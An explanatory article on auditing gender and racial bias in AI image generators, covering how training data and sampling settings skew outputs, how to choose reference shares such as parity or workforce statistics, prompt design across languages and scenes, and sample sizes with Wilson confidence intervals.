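# Measuring gender and racial bias in AI image generators, and what prompt rewriting and output filtering can fix

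## How image generators end up drawing skewed groups of people

An AI image generator is a model that makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI and Stability AI released some of the first realistic ones to the public in 2022, and people now use them for stock photographs, advertisements, children's books and news illustration.

A *neutral prompt*, such as "a photo of a doctor", specifies no gender, race or skin tone, but the doctor in the image will have all three. Over many images, these traits can be distributed very unevenly. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL, a generator from 2023, to make 10,000 images of doctors and 10,000 of nurses. Their classifier labeled fewer than 5% of the doctors and more than 99% of the nurses as women.

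To measure such a skew, an auditor picks an attribute, such as perceived gender, labels the figure in each image, and calculates the share of images with each label. The labels record only appearance, because a generated figure has no actual identity. Suppose an auditor labels 100 images generated for one occupation, 80 as men and 20 as women, when women make up 30% of the workforce in that occupation and 25% of the matching pictures in the training data.

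### From prompt to picture

Most current generators share a three-part design, according to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026). A text encoder turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. A large network uses those numbers to build a compressed version of the picture, which saves computation, and a decoder expands it to full size. Some products also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the encoder, following standing instructions from the operator (a system prompt).

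*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) describes how image generators build a picture by denoising. The process starts with random noise. At each step, the network estimates how much of the current picture is noise and removes part of that estimate. Some methods then add a little fresh noise before the next step. Early versions needed about a thousand steps, but later ones can use as few as 20. Because the starting noise differs every time, the same prompt produces a different person every time, so an audit has to look at a whole batch of images.

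One setting matters a good deal here. During training, developers withhold the caption now and then, so that the network learns to make its estimate both with a prompt and without one. When it generates, it combines the two:

guided estimate = with prompt + *w* × (with prompt − without prompt)

The number *w* is the guidance strength. Raising it usually makes images look better and match the prompt more closely, but also makes them less varied. Roos and colleagues suspect that raising it also worsens bias, because guidance steers images towards the average look of whatever the prompt names.

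Some simplified arithmetic makes the suspicion plausible. Suppose that without a prompt the generator draws women and men equally often, and that for the invented occupation it has learned the odds in its training pictures, one woman to three men. If guidance acted on gender alone, it would raise those odds to the power 1 + *w*. At *w* = 1 they become one to nine, and the share of women falls from 25% to 10%. A *w* of about 0.26 would give the 20 women in 100. Real guidance acts on the whole picture and doesn't follow such a simple rule, so this is only a reason to test the setting. Roos and colleagues showed by experiment, on small models trained on deliberately biased data and on Stable Diffusion, that sampling settings can increase or reduce bias without changing the trained model. An audit that omits its settings is therefore hard to repeat. AlDahoul and colleagues report using 40 steps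 and a guidance scale of 5.

Smith and colleagues identify four places where an operator can intervene to change the output: the prompt, the encoder's numbers, the network's weights (through further training) and the denoising loop. The operator can also check the finished image and decide whether to show it. Changing the prompt and screening the finished image are the easier options because neither needs access to the inside of the model.

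### What the training pictures contribute

Generators learn from pictures and captions that developers collect from the web. For years researchers blamed those collections for the skew but could not check, because the collections did not record who was in the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) supplies that record for a public set of 400 million captioned images. A detection program found the people, and three vision-language models labelled a sample of them. Classifiers for perceived gender and race, trained on the cases where the models agreed, then labelled the rest, about 200 million figures.

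About 42% of the figures were men, 35% were women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. More than half had no usable cue for race. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. On race, two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier.

Captions matter as much as the number of people from each group, because they link words to faces. Girrbach and colleagues selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. In those images, men appeared 57% more often than their overall share would predict, Black people 51% more often, people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often, and White people 22% less often.

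Girrbach and colleagues tested whether this carries over into generated images. For each of a large set of words for roles and traits ("sailor", "homeowner"), they took the captions containing the word, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and computed the share of women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 images per word and computed the same share. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, and a linear fit accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. When they included CLIP, a widely used text-and-image encoder, they estimated that this relationship accounted for 60–70% of gender bias.

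That is strong evidence that direct co-occurrence drives much of the skew, but the percentage describes differences between words, so it does not mean that two thirds of the gap for "doctor" comes from the data. A generator that pushed every word further from an even split could fit the line just as well. The Stable Diffusion versions were also trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger sister collection that the team expected to be similar. The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words co-occurred with people who were not White.

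The make-up of a whole image collection is evidently a poor guide to what one prompt returns. AlDahoul and colleagues found that women and men were equally common in a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, but when they asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a photo of a person", 65% of the images showed men. White faces made up 63% of the sample but 47% of the output. Whether a generator exaggerates its data is a separate question, and the answer depends on the baseline.

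Other parts of the generator may add to the skew. The text encoder was also trained on web data, and if its numerical representation of "doctor" is close to its representation of men, images of doctors will lean male from the start. Smith and colleagues also suspect the compression stage, which may discard details of skin tone or facial structure that were rare in the training data.

### Who appears and how they are shown

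The chance of getting a particular image from a prompt splits into two parts:

P(image | prompt) = Σ over groups *g* of P(*g* | prompt) × P(image | *g*, prompt)

The probability of an image is the chance that a member of a group appears, multiplied by the chance of this exact image given that group, added up over all groups. The chance that each group appears is *who appears*. The range of images a group gets when it appears is *how they are shown*, and a systematic difference between groups in that range is *depiction bias*. In the invented case, the counts estimate who appears, at 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, but they can't be used to tell whether the 20 women look younger than the men, smile more or wear a different uniform.

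In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) measured who appears in generated images and how they are shown, using three generators in the spring of 2025. When they requested portraits of "a person", 73% of the results were women. When they requested "a competent person", 23% were, and Stable Diffusion produced no women in 64 attempts. They also explicitly requested equal numbers of men and women, and found that the women's heads tilted further to the side, by an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for the men's. Balancing the numbers of men and women could not remove this difference, because they were already equal.

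Image generators can also show less variety within some groups than others. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 faces for each of six races and measured how closely each face resembled the others of its race. White faces varied most. Middle Eastern faces varied least, with an average similarity of 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical, and all the men in a small sample had beards. Further training on a more varied set of photographs reduced the average similarity to 0.41. The ranking depends on the face-recognition network used to measure similarity. A network that distinguishes White faces better than other faces would produce some of the same gap even if the generated faces were equally varied.

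An operator can balance the numbers of women and men by generating extra images and discarding some, but this doesn't change how the women in the remaining images are depicted.

### Bias, fairness and the kinds of bias

A count of 20 women in 100 images is a measurement, but calling it unfair requires someone to say what the number should have been and defend that answer. Smith and colleagues make the same distinction. They use *bias* for a measured disparity and *fairness* for a standard that somebody has argued for, and they complain that researchers often use the words interchangeably. By their definitions, a study that reports gaps without naming a standard has investigated bias, even if its title says "fairness".

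They sort the biases in the literature into six kinds, with examples from earlier audits.

| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some groups appear more often than others | A neutral occupation prompt returns mostly men |
| Stereotyping | Images tie a group to a role, trait or setting that the prompt never mentioned | "A person stealing" returns dark-skinned faces |
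| Amplification | The skew in the output exceeds the skew in the training data | "Engineer" returns about 10% women, against 25% in the training set |
| Composition | People in a scene swap into the expected roles | "Boy feeding woman" returns a woman feeding a boy |
| Censorship | Filters block or alter content about certain groups | A system refuses "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" |
| Fidelity | Errors are more common for some groups | White torsos with Black limbs |

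Censorship bias is easier for an auditor to miss than the other kinds, because a refusal produces no image and so isn't included in a count of finished images unless someone records it separately.

### The first audits

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the earliest audits, run on the original Stable Diffusion. The researchers completed the prompt "A photo of the face of" with one of ten descriptions or ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. "An attractive person" produced pale, often blue-eyed faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown-skinned, bearded ones. They also compared the occupation images with US labour statistics. Their method classed 99% of the software developers in the images as white, compared with 56% in the workforce, and all the flight attendants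 as female, compared with a slight majority in the workforce.

The team chose striking cases to draw attention to the problem, so the audit shows that extreme skews existed but gives little evidence of how common they were. The word "amplifies" in the title describes the images relative to American society. Roos and colleagues point out that comparing images with real-world statistics cannot show whether the model exaggerated its training data or merely repeated it.

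*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luccioni and colleagues in 2023 detected the gender of figures in images using BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. Several later audits used BLIP's successor. The field grew quickly but focused mostly on gender. Of the 36 papers the survey reviewed, 32 dealt with gender, 23 of those with occupations, and only six considered genders other than male and female.

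The figures from those years are out of date, and they never applied to generators in general. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* reports on 400 images of hospital executives from each of three systems. Men appeared in 86.5% of the images from DALL·E, 69.5% of those from Midjourney and 50.3% of those from Google's Imagen. Even a single model can skew either way. Using Stable Diffusion XL, AlDahoul and colleagues got 65% men for "a photo of a person", while Weinmann and colleagues got 87.5% women for "color portrait photograph of a person". Other settings may have differed as well as the wording.

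### Do generated faces change what viewers believe?

Skewed images matter more if they change what people believe. AlDahoul and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) tested whether they do in four preregistered survey experiments with US residents. Each participant saw six generated faces, answered a few questions about each, and then estimated a percentage: how many Americans in some profession are White, how many are men, how many Middle Eastern men have beards, or how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Some participants saw a uniform set, such as six male accountants, from the ordinary generator, and others saw a mixed set from a retrained version. The researchers told some participants that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

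On all four questions, viewers of the mixed sets gave less stereotyped estimates than people who saw no images. Viewers of the uniform sets gave more stereotyped estimates on three questions, but their estimates of the share of White people in a profession did not differ significantly. Telling viewers that an AI or an artist had made the images made no detectable difference, so an "AI-generated" label may offer little protection. These results compare viewers' estimates with other people's guesses, so a less stereotyped estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

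*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) found a similar shift with a different task. Its 100 participants repeatedly picked, from six real faces of different race and gender, the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between picks, they saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of them White men, three at a time for a second and a half. Picks of White men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group shown abstract patterns instead, the share barely changed, from 28% to 27%. Both teams measured the effect soon after the viewing, and how long it lasts is unknown.

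## Choosing what to compare the images with

Before calling 20 women in 100 images too few, an auditor has to choose a standard. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define bias as a subtraction:

bias = share in the images − share in the reference distribution

The reference distribution is the set of shares that the auditor treats as ideal. For the invented occupation there are three obvious candidates.

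| Reference | Women in the reference | Women in the images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (equal shares) | 50% | 20% | 30 points below |
| Workforce | 30% | 20% | 10 points below |
| Matching training pictures | 25% | 20% | 5 points below |

All three comparisons show too few women here. If the generator had drawn 40 women, it would be 10 points below parity but 10 points above the workforce share, so an auditor using parity could ask for more women and one using the workforce share could ask for fewer. Whether a remedy is sufficient also depends on the comparison. Raising the count from 20 to 30 closes the workforce gap but leaves two thirds of the parity gap.

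### Equal shares

A parity target works for any prompt, including the many that have no matching population. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a tool that looks up demographic statistics for a prompt. When none exist, as for "a happy person", the tool uses equal shares of the six skin types in the Fitzpatrick scale, a classification from dermatology. Parity also avoids reproducing the job market's inequalities in the images.

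The survey experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues lend it some support, because mixed sets of faces made viewers' estimates less stereotyped. But the mixed sets for gender were half women, and none matched the workforce, so the experiments don't show whether 50% women does more good than 30%.

The usual objection to parity is that it ignores base rates. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites labour statistics showing that women hold about 4% of construction labouring jobs in the United States. Parity would show women in these jobs at more than twelve times their actual share. That seems fine for a recruitment poster but misleading for an article about who works on building sites.

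With more than two groups, parity also depends on how the auditor divides people up. In Nizam and Davis's worked example, a language model estimated that doctors are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Parity across these four groups would mean 25% each. If the auditor split "other" into three groups, the target for each group would drop to about 17%.

Many researchers adopt parity without defending it. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), an audit that covers Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, introduces it as "one of the most popular fairness notions in machine learning". Smith and colleagues found that researchers across the field largely do not defend their choice of precise targets. They ask researchers to explain each choice and its trade-offs.

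### Workforce and census shares

Anyone can check a workforce target, and an operator who meets it can answer the charge that its images misrepresent the real world. The main objection is that such a target copies existing inequality. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used US labour statistics as their reference but warned that a generator that matches them is not necessarily fair, because the real distribution is itself biased. For very unequal jobs, matching can also look the same as exclusion. If a generator draws women as 4% of construction labourers, someone who makes four pictures will get four men about 85% of the time.

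The reference number also depends on how researchers define an occupation. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Women fell short of their US workforce share by 20 to 31 points on average, depending on the generation, and by 26 to 46 points in the occupations that women have historically dominated. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a workforce share of 46%, a weighted average of the US figures for janitors (about 29% women) and for maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Women made up 8–20% of the cleaners in the images, so the shortfall is 9–21 points against janitors and 69–81 points against maids and housekeepers. The 48% figure for "scientist" similarly combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%).

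Researchers must also choose whose workforce to compare the images with. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) ran 75 occupation prompts through 13 commercial generators in the summer of 2025 and compared the images with both US and global labour data. Contreras works for Aymara, a company that sells such tests.

| Type of profession | Men in US workforce | Men in global workforce | Men in the images |
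|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

A general lean towards men describes the three rows better than Contreras's conclusion that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes relative to labour data. The first row fits that conclusion, but in the last row the images contain slightly more men than either workforce does, so they are less stereotyped than reality.

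Comparing race is also difficult because labour statistics use categories such as "Asian", while many auditors measure skin tone, which they can see in an image. Nizam and Davis point out that racial categories and skin tones do not correspond one to one. Their tool can use the workforce's racial proportions as a target when requesting images, but they do not claim that the resulting skin tones confirm that the images met it.

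### Training data and the dispute over amplification

A comparison with the training pictures answers a narrower question: did the generator add skew of its own? Zhang and colleagues show that the ideal drops out of this calculation:

(output − ideal) − (training data − ideal) = output − training data

Comparing a generator's images with its training data shows whether the model amplifies the bias in that data. People who disagree about what is fair can still agree on the result, which helps a developer decide whether to work on the data or the model. This comparison is a weak standard of fairness, because a generator trained only on pictures of men could pass by producing only pictures of men. Outsiders often can't make the comparison, since many companies keep their training data private.

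Gupta and Brown's "amplification gap" is a distance from the workforce, so it doesn't bear on this question.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared output with training pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training data were public. They measured how much further the output was from an even split than the training pictures were:

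amplification = |% women in output − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

For the invented occupation this gives 30 − 25 = 5 points. The study took 62 occupations, wrote four neutral prompts for each, and generated 500 images per prompt. It also sampled 500 training captions that mentioned each occupation. A program labelled gender in both sets of images. On average, version 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew by 12.57 points.

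About 60% of the training captions stated the person's gender, whereas the test prompts never do. People tend to state gender when it is unusual. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, but only 30% of those for men did. The fairer comparison is therefore with pictures whose captions don't mention gender, and those are more skewed. For "engineer", women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures, in 40% of those whose captions stated a gender, and in 10% of the rest. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the generator drew. Smith and colleagues give this as an example of amplification, but Seshadri and colleagues use it to show how apparent amplification can vanish.

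They repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that matched more and more closely.

| What they compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Test prompts with all captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Test prompts with captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Test prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.76 |
| Test prompts with captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
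| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions that state no gender | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates the amplification, because a caption that says "female mechanic" already specifies the gender. The 2.05 figure is more informative. Both differ from zero by more than chance would explain, and with captions that met both conditions, images prompted with "A portrait photo of" an occupation still showed 8.72 points of amplification. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the choice of comparison, but some remains unexplained.

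This explains the skew but doesn't reduce it for users. People type short prompts, and when they asked this generator for an engineer, they got an image of a man nine times out of ten.

Later work has not settled the matter, and Zhang and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. To try to remove the effect of captions, they trained generators that take no prompt on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes, then used the same classifier to compare 10,000 generated images with real ones. The average shift was below one point for clear-cut attributes. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, it was at least 3 to 5 points and depended on the classifier's cutoff. This suggests that image generation alone adds little skew, though most of the attributes were not demographic and commercial generators do take prompts.

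*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and Akhtar, 2025) found that, starting from the same random noise, deeper networks tended to draw the majority group where shallower ones had drawn the minority. Sampling settings also affect the skew. In the small models that Roos and colleagues trained, weak guidance and few denoising steps made the skew smaller than in the training data, while strong guidance made it larger. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men among lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% when only the number of steps changed.

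The 5-point gap is therefore the least reliable of the three in the invented audit. Suppose half of the training captions state a gender, and women appear in 35% of the pictures with those captions and 15% of the others. The overall figure is still 25%, but the generator's 20% is 5 points too high when compared with the 15% for captions that, like the prompt, don't state a gender.

### Equal quality

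An auditor can also check whether the generator works equally well for each group, instead of comparing counts. Smith and colleagues call this performance parity, which covers image quality and how faithfully the images follow the prompt.

Naik and Nushi tested the first of these on DALL·E 2. They compared its portraits of announcers with image-search results for the same gender and occupation, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. The portraits of men scored 164 and those of women scored 237. The generated women varied less and mostly looked East Asian, and Naik and Nushi suspect that lack of variety causes much of the difference in such scores. Quality was generally better for the gender that appeared more often when the prompt didn't specify one. They also found that 24% of Stable Diffusion's images of "a female police officer" showed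 men.

This standard needs no population statistics, and hardly anyone would defend worse pictures of women. But it doesn't cover who appears when the prompt is neutral, so a generator that draws only male doctors by default could still pass. The score also depends on the search results, which are themselves skewed.

### From a target to a pass mark

None of these references defines how close is close enough. Smith and colleagues use *target fairness* for work that names an ideal and measures the distance to it. *Threshold fairness* adds a tolerance band and a rule for passing, ideally one that allows for sampling and labelling error. Most of the studies they reviewed either name a target without a threshold or don't name a target at all.

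With a band of 5 points either side, the invented generator fails against parity (45–55%) and the workforce (25–35%), and narrowly passes against the training data (20–30%). With a band of 10 points, it also passes against the workforce. An auditor who sets the width after seeing the results can decide whether the generator passes, so Smith and colleagues want researchers to register the width beforehand.

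Naik and Nushi's study is an early example of using a band, in this case within 5 percentage points of the US workforce figure. They generated 50 images for each occupation and had three people label each image. The share of women fell within the band in 8 of 43 occupations for DALL·E 2 and in 7 for the first Stable Diffusion. Fifty images is a small sample for such a narrow band. If a generator's true share matched a workforce figure of 30% exactly, its sample would fall within the band only about 56% of the time. Even so, a perfect generator should have passed in about half of the occupations or more, so the small samples don't explain a result as low as 8. The correlation between generated and workforce shares was still 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. The generators ranked the occupations roughly correctly by share of women but got many of the shares wrong, which an auditor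 who reported only the correlation would have missed.

But the study has no rule for how many of the 43 occupations a generator must get right. This may be why Smith and colleagues list it under target fairness in one place and give it as an example of threshold fairness in another. One of their clearest cases of threshold fairness is *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which measures the distance from a stated reference such as official US statistics.

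A significance test is a poor substitute for a band of acceptable values. Contreras reports that several generators, including Imagen 4 Fast at 57.3%, did not differ significantly from 50% men. With only 75 images per generator, a gap of 7 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The same generator could fail a larger audit, so a significance test makes it easier to pass with a small sample.

Developers sometimes report figures with no demographic target. The fairness section of *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on an earlier generator, gives the spread of perceived age, gender and skin tone, and the percentage of prompts for which every image fell into a single category. Avoiding uniform results is a very weak standard, which the invented generator meets with 80 men and 20 women.

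Smith and colleagues accept a target without a threshold for exploratory work and for comparing models. They want a threshold when someone claims that a generator is fair or ready to deploy, or that a remedy has worked. Without one, a developer who raises the number of women from 20 to 23 can claim success.

### Letting the use decide how much to test

The same skew matters more in some settings than in others. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Context Matters* that the requirements of a gender-bias audit be based on the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, which classifies systems largely by what people use them for. They leave out the top tier because the Act bans those uses.

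| Tier | Example | What the audit should include |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Police sketches of suspects | Gender counts, tests for hidden associations, and tests of effects on later tasks, repeated across prompts and random seeds, with full documentation |
| Limited risk | Public health campaigns, news media | Gender counts against a stated target first, then association tests and checks such as whether safety filters flag one gender more often |
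| Minimal risk | Classroom and creative illustration | Gender counts on relevant prompts, with stricter tests if the use changes |

For each use, the auditor fills in a card that records the setting, the expected harm and the reason for each test. The possible harms are skewed representation, stereotyping, degrading portrayal, worse service for one gender, and influence on decisions or on beliefs about who belongs in a role. The researchers proposed which tests to use for each tier, and the Act does not require this matching. They have not yet tried the whole procedure with working auditors.

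The scheme helps an auditor decide how much evidence to collect, but not which target or band width to use, since those depend on the purpose of the picture. A police sketch should match what the witness said, which is a standard of quality, so neither parity nor crime statistics makes sense as a target. There is a good argument for parity in a campaign to recruit engineers, but workforce shares are easier to justify in an illustration of who does a job today. Operators in the United States also face legal doubts about any demographic target.

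### Can a group do badly at 50/50?

Smith and colleagues warn that a developer can "hit 50/50 while still under-serving a group", and the evidence supports this in more than one way.

An average can hide opposite skews. A generator that drew only men as engineers and only women as nurses would average 50% men over the two prompts. Contreras's figures show a milder case, in which men made up 61% of all the images but averaged 93% in one type of profession and 22.5% in another. Applying the target to each prompt separately removes this problem.

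Images of fifty women and fifty men can still differ in quality, as those of the announcers did, or in what the people are doing. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the prompt specifies the gender and the man does the job while the woman poses for the camera.

The warning applies just as much to a workforce target, since the images can show women posing whether there are 30 of them or 50. It therefore gives little reason to prefer one count over another, but it is a strong reason to check separately how each group looks and what its members are doing, whichever count the auditor chooses.

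## Writing the prompts and deciding how many images to draw

The share of women in a generator's images depends on the prompt, so an auditor has no single figure to compare with a target. The two conflicting results for Stable Diffusion XL suggest that a change of wording may be enough to shift the images from mostly men to mostly women.

*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) divides gender tests into two types. A context-to-gender test leaves gender out of the prompt and counts how often each gender appears. A gender-to-context test states the gender and checks whether the rest of the picture differs between genders. Of the 22 test designs the paper lists, 15 fill in a fixed template such as "a photo of [description]", and 11 use occupations.

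| Prompt | Example | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "a person" | The default figure | Links between groups and jobs, places or behaviour |
| Occupation | "a doctor" | Links between groups and jobs, which labour statistics can put in context | Life outside paid work |
| Activity, object or trait | "a homeowner" | Stereotypes about home, money and leisure | Often has no matching population statistics |
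| Fuller scene | Someone collapses on a subway platform | Who takes which role | Which word caused the skew |
| Matched pair | "a male announcer", "a female announcer" | Differences in depiction | Who appears by default |

Templates change one word at a time, so results for different occupations are easy to compare, but few people write prompts that way. Photo captions and prompts from real users are more natural, but they differ from one another in many ways at once. In *GradBias*, D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024) try to separate the effects of these differences by measuring how much each word in a prompt influences the bias.

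Girrbach and colleagues went beyond occupations, testing words such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They compared the results with training captions containing the same word. No labour survey counts homeowners, so this is one of the few comparisons available for such prompts besides parity.

### The same occupation in two languages

In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) tested how a prompt's form and language affect the result. They wrote prompts for 151 occupations in several forms. The direct English form is "A photo of the face of an accountant", the indirect form describes the work without naming the job, and the group form requests several accountants. The German prompts use the same three forms, plus one with the feminine noun and one with a spelling that covers all genders. Five generators from 2023 and 2024 each drew four images per prompt, which gave 21,140 images from 1,057 prompts.

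A classifier labelled the faces as White, Black, Asian or Indian. Four of the five generators drew a larger share of White faces for German prompts.

| Generator | White faces, English prompts | White faces, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

An English-only audit of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would have missed most of its skew for German users. DALL·E 3's results hardly changed between English and German prompts, probably because it automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English. Its image model may never have received the German wording.

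The gender results are harder to interpret. The ordinary German noun for an accountant is grammatically masculine, so the direct German prompt isn't fully neutral. Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more than 80% men for such prompts. In the pooled results, women made up 30% of construction and maintenance workers in German, compared with 14% in English. Some of the German prompts use the feminine noun, which specifies a woman. If the pooled results include images from those prompts, that could account for much of the difference.

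Indirect and group prompts produced less skew than direct ones in both languages. But images from indirect prompts matched the named occupation less well on an automatic similarity score, so some of the reduction in skew may come from pictures that no longer show the job clearly.

### Ordinary scenes and emergencies

A portrait of one person can't show who rescues whom. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven generators, including GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Seedream 5, and six emergencies: a drowning, a fall on a subway platform, a fall in the street, a fire, a car accident and a flood. Each prompt described the place and the event and asked for the reaction of a "nearby person". Blank prompts gave no details about that person, while controlled prompts added a word such as "female" or "older". Each generator produced 10 images for each of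 60 prompts, for a total of 4,200 emergency images. The researchers also collected 1,050 images of matched scenes without an emergency.

With blank prompts, men made up 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders. Tang and colleagues measured skew as the average number of percentage points between each group's share and an equal share. The average skew across gender, age and skin tone rose from 13.8 in the ordinary scenes to 22.1 in the emergencies, and the skew for gender alone rose from 15.5 to 27.3. An audit of only the ordinary scenes would have understated the overall skew in emergencies by more than a third.

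All seven generators departed from equal shares, with overall scores from 17.6 for Gemini to 37.1 for Qwen-Image-2512. The seven scores average 26.9, higher than the 22.1 for all images together, probably because pooling lets opposite skews partly cancel out. Small differences between generators mean little. Tang and colleagues give only a combined total for blank and controlled prompts, but if they used one blank prompt per emergency, each generator's score rests on about 60 images, too few to separate GPT-Image-1.5 at 24.6 from Qwen-Image-2 at 23.7.

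With the controlled prompts, bystanders labelled as men helped in 62% of the images and those labelled as women in 56%, a difference that counting men and women would miss. The gap was much larger for Seedream 5, whose score implies that it drew one gender helping about 2.6 times as often as the other.

### Letting a language model propose the biases

In all these tests, the researchers decided in advance which attributes to measure. *OpenBias* (2024) describes a system in which a language model reads a set of captions and suggests biases that might appear in images made from them. The generator then draws images from the captions, and a model that answers questions about pictures labels the results. The evaluation used 100 captions per bias and 10 images per caption. In a user study, people agreed with the system about the direction of a bias 67% of the time.

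Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, start from a single prompt of any kind. GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, lists biases that the prompt might trigger and writes counterfactual prompts, which are copies with one characteristic changed. The generator draws 48 images for the original and 48 for each copy. A vision model then answers questions about every image, and the system counts the words in its answers. It compares the original with each copy as follows:

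similarity = Σ smaller of the two counts for each word / Σ larger of the two counts for each word

The system compares the images for "a computer programmer" with those for a male programmer and a female one. Much closer resemblance to the male set indicates a male bias, while equal resemblance to both indicates little gender bias. For "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew mostly Greek figures, and the system rated culture, gender and facial expression as the most biased characteristics.

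Chinchure and colleagues checked GPT-3's proposals on 100 prompts. For each prompt, five people judged ten possible biases, some from GPT-3 and the rest chosen at random. They agreed with 90% of GPT-3's proposals. GPT-3 had proposed only 54% of the biases they marked as relevant, but 87% of the common social ones, such as gender. The participants could choose only from the ten listed biases, so the test did not cover any others.

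Later papers found more gaps in OpenBias. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that OpenBias correctly detected 31.1% of the biases in a new benchmark, while AutoDebias detected 91.6%. The AutoDebias team built the benchmark, which includes details such as sleeve tattoos that OpenBias was not designed to detect. *MineTheGap* (2025), which automatically searches for prompts that produce biased images, also lists captions whose biases OpenBias missed.

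For an audit of gender and race, these systems are most useful in a first round, to suggest prompts and characteristics the auditor hadn't considered. The auditor should then finalize the list and draw new images for the measurement. Otherwise the audit will include some skews that were selected because they looked large by chance in the first round.

### How many images are enough?

The 20 women in 100 images of the invented occupation are a sample from all the images the generator could draw for that prompt. Another 100 might include 15 women or 26. A confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit the count reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it works for small samples and for shares near zero:

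interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of images, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 13% to 29%. Parity and the 30% workforce share are outside it, but the 25% share in the training pictures is inside. The auditor can conclude that this prompt returns too few women by the first two standards, but can't tell whether the generator has added any skew beyond what was in its training data.

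The same observed share supports different conclusions at different sample sizes.

| Women / images | 95% interval | References it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 10 | 6–51% | None |
| 10 / 50 | 11–33% | Parity |
| 20 / 100 | 13–29% | Parity, workforce |
| 80 / 400 | 16–24% | Parity, workforce, training pictures |

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable for small samples. For 2 women in 10 images, it gives −5% to 45%, which includes impossible values and wrongly appears to rule out parity. For no women in 10 images, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the generator certainly never draws women. The Wilson interval for that same result is 0% to 28%.

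An auditor should choose the number of images before starting, based on the smallest gap that matters. If the generator's true share is 20%, a confidence interval from 100 images will exclude the 30% workforce share only about two times in three. Excluding the 25% training share four times in five would take about 560 images. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many images.

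An auditor may need more images to pass a generator than to fail it. The interval from 100 images is about 16 points wide, so it can't fit inside a tolerance band of 5 points either side of the target. Even if the observed share equaled the 30% workforce target, it would take over 300 images for the whole interval to fall within the band.

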